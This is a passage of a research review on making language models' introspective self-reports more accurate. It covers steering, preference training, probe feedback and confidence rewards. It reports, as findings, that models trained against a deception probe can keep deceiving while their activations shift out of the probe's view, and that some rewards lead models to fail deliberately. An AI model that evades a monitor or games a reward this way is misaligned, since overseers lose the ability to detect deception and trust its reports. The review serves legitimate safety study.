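They trained it on 400 concepts, with ten injected and ten sham examples for each. On injected examples, the target was a sentence saying that the model detected an injected thought about the word, followed by the word itself. On sham examples, the target was a sentence saying that it detected none. They varied the layer and strength of the injections and trained for one pass through the 8,000 examples.

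On 100 concepts that were not in the training data, the vector improved detection when placed at any of a broad range of layers. It worked best at layer 29, where detection rose by 74.7 percentage points and detection with correct naming rose by 54.7, still without false alarms. When the researchers began the reply with a statement that the model had detected a thought, the model named the concept 21.9 points more often, though this gain appeared in a narrower range of layers.

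The vector is the same on injected and sham trials, so it carries no information about whether a concept was injected or which one. That information has to come from the injection. The improvement in naming the concept also suggests that more of this information reached the answer, because a greater tendency to say "yes" cannot improve naming in replies that already begin with "yes". But some of that improvement may come from practice with the answer format.

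The higher detection rate alone doesn't show whether sensitivity rose, because there were no false alarms before or after training. With a corrected false-alarm rate of 0.5%, d' after training is at least 3.2. The original model might in principle have been that sensitive already, but with a criterion so strict that it almost never answered "yes". Even then, the intervention would be useful, since the trained model detects many more injections with no visible increase in false alarms.

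Macar and colleagues favour an explanation close to this one. The vector helped even when they injected the concept at a later layer than the vector, and the best layers for injection stayed much the same. They infer that the vector amplifies parts of the network that already support detection. The logit lens shows it pushing towards "yes" in layers 33 to 36, and it suppresses the most important of the gate features that promote "no". They conclude that it mainly produces a more assertive style of reporting.

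That style did not help with other kinds of self-report. In one test, the model was asked whether it had written a reply or someone else had inserted it. The share of inserted replies it denied writing fell from 36.3% to 16.1%, and the share of its own replies it wrongly denied writing fell from 5.6% to 3.1%. Those rates correspond to a drop in d' from 1.24 to 0.88, so the model became worse at telling the two kinds of reply apart as well as less likely to deny writing either.

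The vector that made the model's reports about injected concepts more accurate also made its account of its reasons less complete. Another test added hints to multiple-choice questions and counted how often the model's written reasoning mentioned a hint that had changed its answer. With the vector, the rate fell from 37.5% to 21.5% on MMLU and from 44.6% to 19.4% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The responses were also about half as long, which Macar and colleagues attribute to the short, declarative sentences in the training data.

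### Training on preferences

Macar and colleagues also investigated why OLMo began to separate injected from sham trials only after direct preference optimization (DPO). In DPO, each example has a chosen reply and a rejected one, and training minimizes

loss = −log σ(β · [gain(chosen) − gain(rejected)])

where a reply's gain is how much its log-probability has risen since training began, σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling factor. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of good replies without comparing them with worse ones.

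The researchers started with the version of OLMo that had received only supervised fine-tuning and trained a series of LoRA adapters on the same 5,000 pairs, using different objectives.

| Further training | Hits minus false alarms (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| Standard DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without reference to the starting model | +12.8 |
| Another loss that contrasts the two replies | +14.3 |
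| DPO with chosen and rejected shuffled at random | +0.6 |
| DPO with chosen and rejected swapped | −21.8 |
| Imitating the chosen replies | −13.5 |
| Imitating them, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model | −15.6 |

A negative score means the model claimed an injection more often when there was none than when there was one. This may happen because injections garble some replies, and the grading model doesn't count those replies as detections.

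The comparison between better and worse replies seems to be what matters. Their subject seems less important, since the pairs came from OLMo's general training data and leaving out any one subject, such as code or mathematics, did not remove the effect. Multilingual examples alone gave a gain of 14.9 points. Macar and colleagues did not determine how the comparison produces the ability.

The effect is modest and depends on the settings. Even after standard DPO, OLMo detected and named only 7.0% of injected concepts. With β at 0.5 instead of 0.1, the score was −0.3. On the base version of Gemma, the best DPO run reached +4.6, while Google's fully trained version scores +38.2. General preference training is meant to improve a model's ordinary answers, and these experiments did not measure whether it did, so introspective accuracy and capabilities could have improved together.

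A more targeted version used about 1,000 pairs of replies in which the chosen reply affirmed internal states and the rejected one denied them. In the most reliable pairs, the chosen reply denied having human feelings but claimed an internal state that serves a similar function. Training on these pairs improved discrimination in all five models tested at the lower injection strength, with false alarms near zero. Rewarding an emotional tone sharply increased false alarms, while rewarding tentative wording had no effect.

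This supports the idea that learned denials suppress correct reports. But the training also teaches the model to make claims about its inner life that nobody can check. A researcher who uses it to improve reports of injections should expect more of those claims, whether or not they are true.

### Changing self-descriptions without making them more accurate

Steering can change what a model says about itself. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) trained probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They asked each model to rate these states from 0 to 9 during conversations, then again while steering along the probe's direction. The rating moved in the expected direction for 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state, with average differences of 0.9 to 2.1 points between steering down and steering up.

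The ratings therefore depend on something in these directions, but they are poor measurements, and those from larger models were no better. A rating followed the probe for its own state more closely than the probes for the other three states in only 9 of the 32 combinations. Asking for a rating shifted the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and so did asking about the length of the previous reply. The ratings mostly tracked the reading after the question and were only weakly related to the state before it, which the question was meant to measure.

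In *When Models Examine Themselves*, Dadfar (2026) prompted Llama 3.1 to make 1,000 numbered observations of its own processing and invent words for what it found. Dadfar built a steering vector from the difference between the model's activations when it used "glint" to describe itself and when it used the word to describe light on a lake. Adding the vector increased the model's use of introspective words by 0.59 standard deviations.

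A model can use more introspective words without describing itself more accurately. Dadfar's best evidence for accuracy is that runs with more words like "loop" also had activations whose size changed more smoothly from token to token (r = 0.44 over 50 runs). The correlation was close to zero when the model used such words to describe things like roller coasters. But Dadfar chose the words after seeing what models wrote and had several activation measures to pair them with, so some of the matches could be due to chance. The runs were also unsteered, so the correlation doesn't show that steering improves the match between words and activations.

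### Steering confidence

A model's confidence is easier to check than its mood because each answer is right or wrong. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) let Gemma 3 27B answer or abstain on 500 four-choice factual questions. They built a steering vector from questions where the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and questions where it preferred its answer only slightly. The abstention rate fell from 66.5% at the low-confidence extreme of steering to 7.0% at the high-confidence extreme.

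Accuracy on the questions the model answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. For every 100 questions, right answers rose from about 20 to 50 and wrong answers from about 14 to 43. This looks like a change in the criterion for answering, since the model answered many more questions without getting better at choosing which ones to answer.

Kumaran and colleagues attribute about two thirds of the effect to probability moving from the abstain option to the answers, and about a quarter to a change in the rule for when to abstain. This division is less informative than it sounds. The model picks the most probable option, so moving probability away from abstaining is almost the same as abstaining less.

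The effect of steering also depends on where researchers add the vector. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that steering at one token position next to the answer changed stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25, and had no effect at control positions.

Adding the same vector for every question tends to raise or lower all the confidence ratings together, which does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) found a likely reason in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The direction that predicted whether an answer would be right was almost perpendicular to the direction that controlled stated confidence. Moving along the confidence direction could raise Mistral-7B's average confidence on mathematics problems from 23% to 99% without using the information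 in the direction that predicted correctness.

They therefore set the steering strength separately for each problem. A probe estimated the model's chance of solving it, and they chose the strength that would make the model state roughly that confidence. Calibration error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points in Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral, and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen.

Calibration error can fall without sensitivity improving. The gap between confidence and success on individual problems is better evidence, and in Mistral it fell from 40.0 to 9.3 points on average. Sensitivity probably did improve, because the probe in Qwen explained 55% of the variation in success on new problems. Miao and Ungar's main results do not include a type-2 AUROC, which would have tested this directly. The gain also depends on an outside classifier that effectively determines what the model reports.

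### The cost to other abilities

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, provide the broadest evidence on side effects. They compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models, using up to 500 concepts. They scored how clearly the replies expressed each concept, then checked for damage to fluency, knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and safety.

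When Yang and colleagues steered models to write about a concept, stronger steering generally caused more damage, and the damage tended to be worse on prompts unlike those used to build the intervention. No activation steering method expressed concepts more strongly than a good prompt without also causing more side effects overall. These results don't directly predict the side effects of steering self-reports, but they make it unsafe to assume that a vector left on all the time is harmless. Prompting is also a serious alternative for improving self-reports, since an explanatory document substantially raised detection in Qwen.

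Most studies of self-report include little evidence about this side effect. Macar and colleagues give no scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics or programming for the model without its refusal direction. They cite earlier work in which removing the direction preserved general capabilities, but their own version lost coherence under strong injections, and it was built to comply with harmful requests. Dadfar checked whether the steered model still refused harmful requests, but used only three prompts. The model refused all three, which is compatible with a true refusal rate as low as 37%.

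There is more evidence on the bias vector. Macar and colleagues tested how it affected the model's ability to spot invented claims in dialogues, answers and summaries, with 10,000 examples of each, and call the changes negligible. Accuracy on dialogues rose by 0.9 points. On answers it stayed at 49%, about what guessing would score on a yes-or-no judgement, so it had little room to fall. On summaries it fell from 70.9% to 67.9%, a small drop but too large to be chance with that many examples. Attempts to bypass the model's safety training succeeded 42.6% of the time, up from 40.2%, a difference that could easily be chance with 500 prompts.

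Steering only at certain times can avoid some of these side effects. Miao and Ungar found that steering a model's confidence while it solved a problem reduced its accuracy, so they asked for the confidence rating in a separate run and didn't steer the solving run. Researchers could similarly apply the bias vector only when someone asks about an injected thought, which would protect the model's judgement of summaries and its written reasoning. But a question about who wrote a reply also asks for a self-report, and the vector makes those answers worse. Researchers would therefore need to know which self-reports the vector improves before deciding when to apply it.

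## Feeding a probe's reading back to the model

Miao and Ungar made a model's stated confidence more accurate by using a probe to set how strongly they steered the model. Other researchers have passed a probe's reading to the model more directly, in one of three ways.

| Design | What goes in | What changes | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in the prompt | A question, plus the probe's reading as text | Nothing in the weights | An answer or self-report that can draw on the reading |
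| Reading as a training label | The model's own replies, with the probe's reading in place of the confidence it stated | The weights, through supervised fine-tuning | A self-report made without the probe |
| Reading as a reward | Replies that the model samples, plus the probe's score for each | The weights, through reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring replies more likely | Replies of the kind the probe scores highly |

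### A better-informed system or a better self-report

Suppose a probe estimates a 32% chance that a model's answer is right. A researcher types that number into the prompt, and the model says it is about 32% sure. The report may well be accurate, but any other model could have repeated the same number. The report also fails Lindsey's internality criterion, because the path from the model's internal state to the report leaves the network and comes back as text. The model has not become better at reading its own state, so without the probe its reports would be no better than before.

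Miao and Ungar's method belongs in the same category. Although their prompt contained no number, the model's stated confidence was nearly a copy of the probe's estimate.

Some work improves what can be read from a model's activations without changing the model's own reports. Kale (2026), for example, in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, trained a predictor on activations from before a model answers to match a probe that reads activations from afterwards. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports that the correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73 with training. But the 0.04 comes from what the models said and the 0.73 from a linear probe, so it is unclear how much of the rise is due to training.

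In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to flag claims that Gemma 3 12B had probably invented. They asked the model to keep, retract or correct each one, and inserted its response into the text. This cut invented claims by about 31% without any training. The method may be enough for anyone who can keep the probe running permanently, but it doesn't improve the reports the model gives without the probe.

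### Predicting labels made from the model's own activations

A prompt can also contain readings for past examples and leave the model to work out the next one. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted this design from neurofeedback, the technique that Cortese and colleagues used on people. They ran sentences about good and bad behaviour through Llama-3.1-8B and gave each one a label:

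label = 1 if v · h > c, otherwise 0

Here h is the average residual-stream vector over the sentence at one layer, v is a direction and c is a cut-off. The prompt listed sentences with their labels, then gave a new sentence and asked for its label. The model's weights stayed fixed.

The model's predictions improved with more examples and were best when v was the direction that separates moral from immoral sentences. They were also fairly good for principal components, which are the directions along which the activations vary, ranked by how much the activations vary along each. The model predicted earlier components better than later ones, and it always did worse than an ideal observer of the activations. Li and colleagues conclude that models can monitor a small part of what their activations contain.

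The difficulty is that a model computes its activations from the sentence, so the sentence also determines any label computed from those activations. If "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" has one label and the same sentence with "hated" in place of "loved" has the other, a reader with no access to the network can guess the labeling rule.

*Can LLMs Introspect?*, by Shashwat Singh, Tal Linzen and Shauli Ravfogel, tests this explanation in two ways. For the principal components, they trained simple classifiers on the input embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before any layer processes it. Given the same number of examples, these classifiers were at least as accurate as the model's own predictions. For the moral direction, they randomly shuffled the moral and immoral labels before training the probe. The probe still defined a direction, so a model with access to its own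 activations could in principle have predicted the resulting labels perfectly. Instead, the model's accuracy fell to near the majority baseline, the score for always giving the more common label. Llama-3.1-70B showed much the same pattern.

Li and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish introspection from ordinary text classification. They could correctly reply that a classifier's success doesn't show how the model succeeded, but that reply doesn't show that the model introspected. They don't claim that the model has any ability beyond what models show in ordinary learning from examples.

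They could better answer the shuffled labels by citing their own results, which suggest that models can report only directions that carry meaning or account for much of the variation in activations. A direction fitted to random labels may do neither, in which case a model with limited introspection would fail to report it, just as a model with none would. A fairer test would use directions that account for as much variation as the ones models can report, but that nobody can predict from the text.

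One could also reply that the models could shift their activations on request even when the experimenters supplied the sentence. But the shift was much smaller than when the models wrote their own sentences, and the labelled examples still showed the models which meaning to aim for. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) removed that clue by having four models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns, with only a score from a probe after each turn. On sentences about sentiment, the probe's output drifted upwards whether the score rewarded positive activations, negative ones or neither, and across three datasets any control was small and inconsistent. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) found that an equally able outside model could choose sentences that moved the score just as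 far. With the sentence fixed, only three of ten models showed any control, of at most about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

Changing the activations but not the text avoids the problem of clues in the input. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict labels for how strongly they favoured a known fact or a contradictory false claim. Injecting a representation of the false claim shifted the predictions. Singh and colleagues answer that the model may be estimating the label from the two names, such as Paris and Rome, and that the injection disturbs this estimate. Classifiers given only the embeddings of two such names predicted the labels at least as well as the models did. The injection therefore shows that the activations affect the report, but not that the model monitors them.

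### Training confidence on a probe's reading

Fine-tuning on probe readings has produced better evidence of improved self-reports. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied two open reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained a linear probe on the activations just before the answer to predict whether that answer would be right. They then replaced the confidence stated in the model's replies to trivia questions with the probe's estimate. For example, Qwen3-14B had wrongly named York as the first British European City of Culture with a confidence of 85, and the edit lowered the confidence to 66 but kept the answer. Xi and colleagues discarded replies whose wording clashed with the new number and fine-tuned on 10,000 of the rest.

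The main method fine-tunes the base version of each model, which also makes the model slightly more accurate. A variant that fine-tunes the reasoning model comes closer to a test in which ability stays fixed. The table gives results before and after this training, without the probe attached.

| Model | Questions | Right answers | Type-2 AUROC | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Same kind as in training | 72.9% → 72.9% | 0.825 → 0.926 | 17.8 → 3.1 |
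| Qwen3-14B | Three other sets | 25.8% → 25.8% | 0.715 → 0.774 | 54.2 → 13.5 |
| Ministral-3-8B | Same kind as in training | 66.4% → 64.4% | 0.669 → 0.904 | 24.7 → 6.4 |
| Ministral-3-8B | Three other sets | 21.3% → 20.6% | 0.636 → 0.778 | 63.4 → 14.2 |

For Qwen, this is a selective gain on factual questions, and more than half of the improvement in AUROC carried over to question sets outside the training data. Ministral improved more, but its accuracy may have dropped slightly. The comparison is imperfect because the "before" scores leave out replies with no usable confidence, which made up 28% of the original Qwen's replies on one of the other sets. Xi and colleagues measured accuracy only on factual questions, so they could have missed damage to other abilities.

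The new labels caused the gain, not the extra training. When Xi and colleagues fine-tuned the base version on the same replies with their original confidence, AUROC was only 0.814 on familiar questions and 0.723 on the others. Their main method also raised AUROC on multiple-choice questions, from 0.729 to 0.854, and from 0.697 to 0.843 on a harder set that was not in the training data.

It is less clear what the models learned to report. The probe was good at predicting which questions Qwen could answer, but much worse at separating right from wrong answers to the same question (AUROC 0.65). A model could match that performance largely by learning which questions tend to be hard. Some of the gain may also come from visible features of the reply. A classifier using reasoning length, signs of hesitation, stated confidence and word probabilities reached 0.858 on familiar questions but only 0.697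 on unfamiliar ones, so such features can't easily explain the improvement on new sets.

The trained models also inherited the probe's errors. When a model gave the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options, both the probe and the trained model's reports still indicated confidence.

A probe is not essential. Xi and colleagues also used an existing method, ConfTuner, to train Qwen's confidence directly on whether its answers were right. In a single run, AUROC reached 0.913 on familiar questions and 0.815 on new question sets, where it was the highest of any method they tried.

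*Making LLMs Say What They Know* (Cacioli, 2026) used probe readings to train LoRA adapters on models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. After training, the stated confidence of models with up to 32 billion parameters separated right from wrong answers about as well as the probe did. The signal carried over to two other question sets, with type-2 AUROCs of 0.757 and 0.834. Replacing activations at the position where the model states its confidence reproduced or removed most of the effect, while replacing them in the middle of the question did not. This suggests that training repaired a route from information already in the model to its stated confidence. But the replacement also changed 17% of answers, so confidence and answers were not completely separate.

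### Rewarding what the probe likes

Prasad and colleagues also used probe readings as a reward. When their monitoring probes flagged a claim, Gemma kept, retracted or corrected it, and other probes scored the response. After 360 steps of reinforcement learning, the full system produced 58% fewer invented claims. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the model inventing fewer claims unprompted. The rest came from its corrections and their effect on the text that followed, both of which depended on the monitoring probes flagging the claims.

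Even those 10 points are an improvement at an ordinary task, stating fewer falsehoods, rather than a gain in introspective accuracy. Prasad and colleagues did not test whether the trained model could identify its false claims without a probe. The training did little harm to other abilities. Scores on nine of ten standard tests moved by no more than a point, while MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

Using a probe as a reward carries a risk that the labels in Xi and colleagues' study largely avoid, since their probe scored the replies before fine-tuning began. Suppose a model's activations contain a part s · u, where s is 1 when the model is deceiving someone and 0 when it isn't, and u is a direction. A linear probe with weights w then responds to deception by

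s · (w · u)

Penalizing this score can change the model in two ways, and both earn the same reward. It can push s to 0, which makes the model honest, or it can turn u perpendicular to w, which makes w · u equal to 0. In the second case, the model deceives as often as before, but the probe gives the same reading whether or not it is deceiving.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, trained models against a deception probe on coding tasks where they could cheat by hard-coding the expected test results. Some models stayed honest, while others kept deceiving in ways the probe did not catch, in some cases because their activations had changed.

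A probe can also fail when nothing rewards the model for evading it. In *The Probe Went Silent*, a blog post about this study, bigsnarfdude (2026) points out that this happened under ordinary reinforcement learning with no penalty from the probe. The AUROC of deception probes from outside the coding domain fell from 0.991 to 0.376, worse than guessing, because the activations had drifted away from the ones the probes were built to read. If a probe detects no deception after training, that is therefore weak evidence of honesty, whether or not the training used the probe.

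Prasad and colleagues guarded against this by passing the trained model's text through a frozen copy of the original model and computing the reward from that copy's activations. Changes in the trained model's activations could not affect the reward, although misleading text still could. They also tested the probes on the trained model, and choosing the best of 32 responses gave almost the same success rate whether the probes read its activations or the original model's. Training therefore need not severely degrade the probes, at least over a short run.

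When a model reports on its own errors, researchers can check its answers directly, so they can detect inaccurate reports even if the probe fails. But the probe may be the only source of the right answer for a report about an internal state. If researchers use the same probe to train the reports and then to grade them, the reports can match the probe while both are wrong. Training a new probe afterwards would help to reveal whether the model now represents the state along a different direction, and injecting a known concept would test the reports without relying on any probe.

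### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have tested whether probe feedback improves a model's unaided self-reports while its answers stay exactly the same. Xi and colleagues matched overall accuracy for Qwen, but their trained model wrote new answers.

A direct test would use the fixed-answer design described earlier, with several recorded answers to each of a few thousand questions. The researcher would train a LoRA adapter on the probe's readings and switch it on only for the judgements, so capability could not change. The researcher would also train a second adapter on the same readings, shuffled among questions of similar difficulty, to measure how much of the gain comes from practice with the format and from recognizing hard questions.

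The researcher would then remove the probe and measure type-2 AUROC on new questions, both across all answers and between right and wrong answers to the same question. The researcher should also give a different model of similar ability the same training and have it judge the same recorded answers. If it does just as well, both models have probably learned from the readings only how to recognize doubtful answers from the text.

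## Fine-tuning a model to know its own errors

Researchers can also train a model's self-reports directly on whether its answers are right, without a probe. The most thorough attempt is ESMA (Evolution Strategy for Metacognitive Alignment), which Park and colleagues tested on the trivia questions described earlier. Every model they trained got better at identifying which questions it could answer. Most also answered more questions correctly, so only some of the results show whether self-knowledge can improve on its own.

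### How ESMA works

ESMA changes a model's weights by trial and error, in rounds of four steps:

1. Make 32 copies of the model and add a little random noise to every weight in each copy.
2. Ask each copy 256 factual questions and, in separate conversations, whether it knows the answer to each one.
3. Score each copy on both its answers and its claims to know.
4. Move the original weights towards the noise in copies that scored above average, and away from the noise in copies that scored below.

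The last step is

θ ← θ + α · (1/32) · Σ Fᵢ εᵢ

where θ is the list of weights, εᵢ is the noise in copy i, Fᵢ is that copy's score in standard deviations from the average, and α is the step size. Park and colleagues ran 750 rounds. The method needs only one total score per copy, so the score can combine answers from conversations that share no text.

The table shows ESMA's reward for one question beside a simpler reward for self-knowledge alone.

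| Factual answer | "Do you know it?" | ESMA's reward | Self-knowledge alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| Right | No | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | No | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Yes | 0 | 0 |

Under the simpler reward, a model scores highest by deliberately answering wrong and then saying that its answer is wrong. If it has a 60% chance of getting a question right, trying to answer and saying the answer is right earns 0.6 on average, while giving a nonsense answer and saying it is wrong always earns 1. When Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small open model, with this reward, it started answering "I don't know" to every question, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. With a smaller step size, type-2 d' reached 0.65, but accuracy still fell from 42.86% to 35.69%.

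Under ESMA's reward, an honest attempt at that question earns 1.2 on average, while failing on purpose earns 1. The reward does less to discourage deliberate failure on questions the model would probably get wrong. Once the model says no, it earns 1 whether its answer is right or wrong, so it gets no extra reward for preserving a 30% chance of success.

### Which results are selective gains

| Model | Right answers | Type-2 d' | Outcome |
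|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 42.86% → 41.86% | 0.20 → 0.93 | Close to selective |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.74% → 55.64% | 0.20 → 0.89 | Small joint gain in accuracy |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.67% → 51.20% | 0.29 → 1.02 | Joint |
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.53% → 55.58% | 0.04 → 0.92 | Joint |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.43% → 60.71% | 0.64 → 0.94 | Joint |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 46.81% → 59.11% | 0.21 → 0.88 | Joint |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 68.96% → 76.18% | 0.90 → 0.95 | Joint |

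Only the first row comes close to a selective gain, and Llama is the next closest. The 15-point rise in Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy may not reflect new knowledge, though. Before training, the 3B model scored seven points below the 1.5B model from the same family, which suggests that it was losing points because of how it answered.

The 1.5B model's accuracy also fell by 1.5 to 2.3 points on three other sets of factual questions, and by 1.6 points on grade-school science questions. These drops are small but consistent. Park and colleagues did not test abilities further from question answering, such as programming.

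The rise in d' from 0.20 to 0.93, which is based on the model's yes-or-no answers, also overstates how much the model learned about itself. Park and colleagues also measured the probability the model gave to "yes", and the type-2 AUROC of that probability rose only from 0.672 to 0.751. If confidence in right and wrong answers follows normal distributions of equal width, these figures correspond to a d' of about 0.63 before training and 0.96 after. On this estimate, the original model's probabilities already separated right answers from wrong ones much better than its yes-or-no answers did, and more than half of the gain came from the yes-or-no answers reflecting information the probabilities already contained.

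Park and colleagues' best evidence that self-knowledge can improve while task accuracy stays nearly the same comes from GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that they included only for comparison. In Qwen2.5 3B, GRPO raised d' from 0.29 to 0.87, while accuracy went from 35.67% to 35.01%. The original 3B model's probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.601, equivalent to a d' of about 0.36, so better use of those probabilities can't explain most of the gain. The improvement also carried over to the three other sets of factual questions, where accuracy fell by 0.4 to 1.1 points.

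### Does the gain carry over?

Training on trivia might teach a model only how to answer one particular prompt. To test this, Park and colleagues put the factual question and the option to say "I don't know" in a single prompt that the models had not seen in training. They measured how often a model's willingness to answer matched its ability to answer correctly. This agreement rose from 52% to 65% in Qwen2.5 1.5B, from 60% to 78% in the 3B model and from 60% to 67% in the 7B model. In the 14B model it fell slightly, from 84.8% to 83.1%. As explained earlier, agreement is weaker evidence than d'.

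The 1.5B model's d' also rose on questions from other sources. It rose from 0.30 to 1.12 on FreebaseQA, another trivia set, but only from 0.39 to 0.66 on WebQuestions and from 0.08 to 0.22 on the science questions. In Chinese, Korean and Spanish, it rose by 0.14 to 0.21, but the model answered fewer than 10% of those questions correctly, so there were few correct answers to tell apart from errors. The training seems to have taught something more general than the prompt, but much of the benefit was limited to questions like those in training.

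ESMA trains a model to know in advance whether it can answer a question, which is also different from noticing a mistake afterwards. Cacioli tested 20 models and found only a weak correlation between withdrawing wrong answers and choosing to answer directly instead of asking for a hint (r = 0.17, with a plausible range of −0.29 to +0.57). Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best at withdrawing wrong answers but chose to answer directly 98.6% of the time. A model trained to say whether it knows an answer may therefore still be poor at judging the answer it gives.

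### A sparse set of weight changes

ESMA alters every weight, but a minority of the changes account for most of the improvement. Park and colleagues ranked the changes in Qwen2.5 1.5B by size and added only the largest 10% to the original model. This raised d' from 0.20 to 0.75, about three quarters of the full gain. The same procedure raised d' from 0.29 to 0.86 in the 3B model and from 0.64 to 0.89 in the 7B model. When they started with the smallest changes instead, d' hardly moved until they had added more than 60% of them.

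Park and colleagues suggest that this could point to a specialized subnetwork for self-knowledge, but the evidence is weak. ESMA builds its changes by averaging random noise, so they should roughly follow a normal curve. On such a curve, the largest 10% of changes account for about 44% of the total squared change, and the smallest half for only 7%. The largest changes would therefore matter most even if no subnetwork existed. The largest 10% also covered about 150 million weights, spread fairly evenly across the model's layers and components. To show that these weights serve self-knowledge in particular, researchers would need to find that changing them affects the model's self-reports much more than its other abilities.

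### Supervised training on right and wrong answers

A simpler approach is to check each of the model's answers, label the question "yes" or "no" accordingly, and train the model to produce that label. Park and colleagues compared this with several other methods.

| Training | 1.5B: right answers | 1.5B: d' | 3B: right answers | 3B: d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.86% | 0.20 | 35.67% | 0.29 |
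| "Yes" and "no" labels | 38.82% | 0.40 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Calibration fine-tuning | 41.77% | 0.43 | 36.95% | 0.41 |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 42.87% | 0.31 | 35.24% | 0.38 |
| GRPO | 42.81% | 0.70 | 35.01% | 0.87 |
| ESMA | 41.86% | 0.93 | 51.20% | 1.02 |

Training on labels raised d' but lowered accuracy by four points. Calibration fine-tuning, which trains a model's confidence to match its success rate, cut the 1.5B model's calibration error from 80.4 to 7.8 percentage points. But type-2 AUROC rose only from 0.672 to 0.699, so the model's confidence became much more realistic on average without becoming much better at picking out its errors.

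R-Tuning, which teaches a model to decline questions outside its knowledge, can even make self-knowledge worse by this measure. When Park and colleagues applied it to the base version of Qwen2.5 1.5B, the model scored well on R-Tuning's own test of when to refuse, but its d' fell from 0.44 to −0.24 and its accuracy fell by half. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports another supervised run that changed a model's confidence without a detectable gain in meta-d'. On science questions the difference in meta-d' was −0.04, with a confidence interval from −0.46 to 0.42, so the result is compatible with either a useful gain or a serious loss.

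### Rewarding honest confidence

A finer reward uses a stated probability instead of a yes or no. Suppose a model's answer has a chance p of being right and the model states confidence q. With a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the average penalty under the Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Once the model has given its answer, its stated confidence affects only the first term, which is smallest when q equals p. If the answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

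The penalty alone has the same flaw as rewarding only self-knowledge, because it is zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong and comes with 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore added 1 point for a right answer. The average reward becomes

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

A model that honestly reports its probability p of being right has an expected reward of p², so it always gains by choosing an answer more likely to be right. This also fixes a flaw in ESMA's reward, which gave a model no more for a 30% chance of success than for no chance at all.

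Not every proper scoring rule works here. If a logarithmic penalty replaces the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, earns −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the combined reward works for bounded scoring rules if the reward for a right answer is large enough. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same Brier reward by averaging over users with different risk tolerances. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a version of the Brier penalty in supervised training to the probability the model gives each possible confidence score.

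Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often lack evidence it needed. They also tested the model on six other question sets.

| Reward in training | HotpotQA: right answers | AUROC | Calibration error (points) | Other sets: right answers | AUROC | Calibration error (points) |
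|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 40 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 46 |
| Right answers and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.69 | 3 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 21 |

The model trained with the Brier term improved on the untrained model in both accuracy and self-knowledge, but the comparison between the two trained models is more informative. They started from the same weights and reached almost the same accuracy on HotpotQA, yet only the model trained with the Brier term gave confidence scores that distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. The term therefore greatly improved self-knowledge while lowering accuracy by at most about a point.

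Training on mathematics gave a similar result, with an AUROC of 0.67 instead of 0.47 and accuracy within 0.2 points. A variant that first imitated another model's written analyses of uncertainty reached an AUROC of 0.78, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 47.8% for the untrained model. The mathematics scores alone would not have shown this drop.

Here too, the trained reports may have drawn on information the model already had. When a model was rewarded only for right answers, the average probability of the words in its answer separated right answers from wrong ones on HotpotQA with an AUROC of 0.72. The Brier-trained model's stated confidence did slightly worse, at 0.69.

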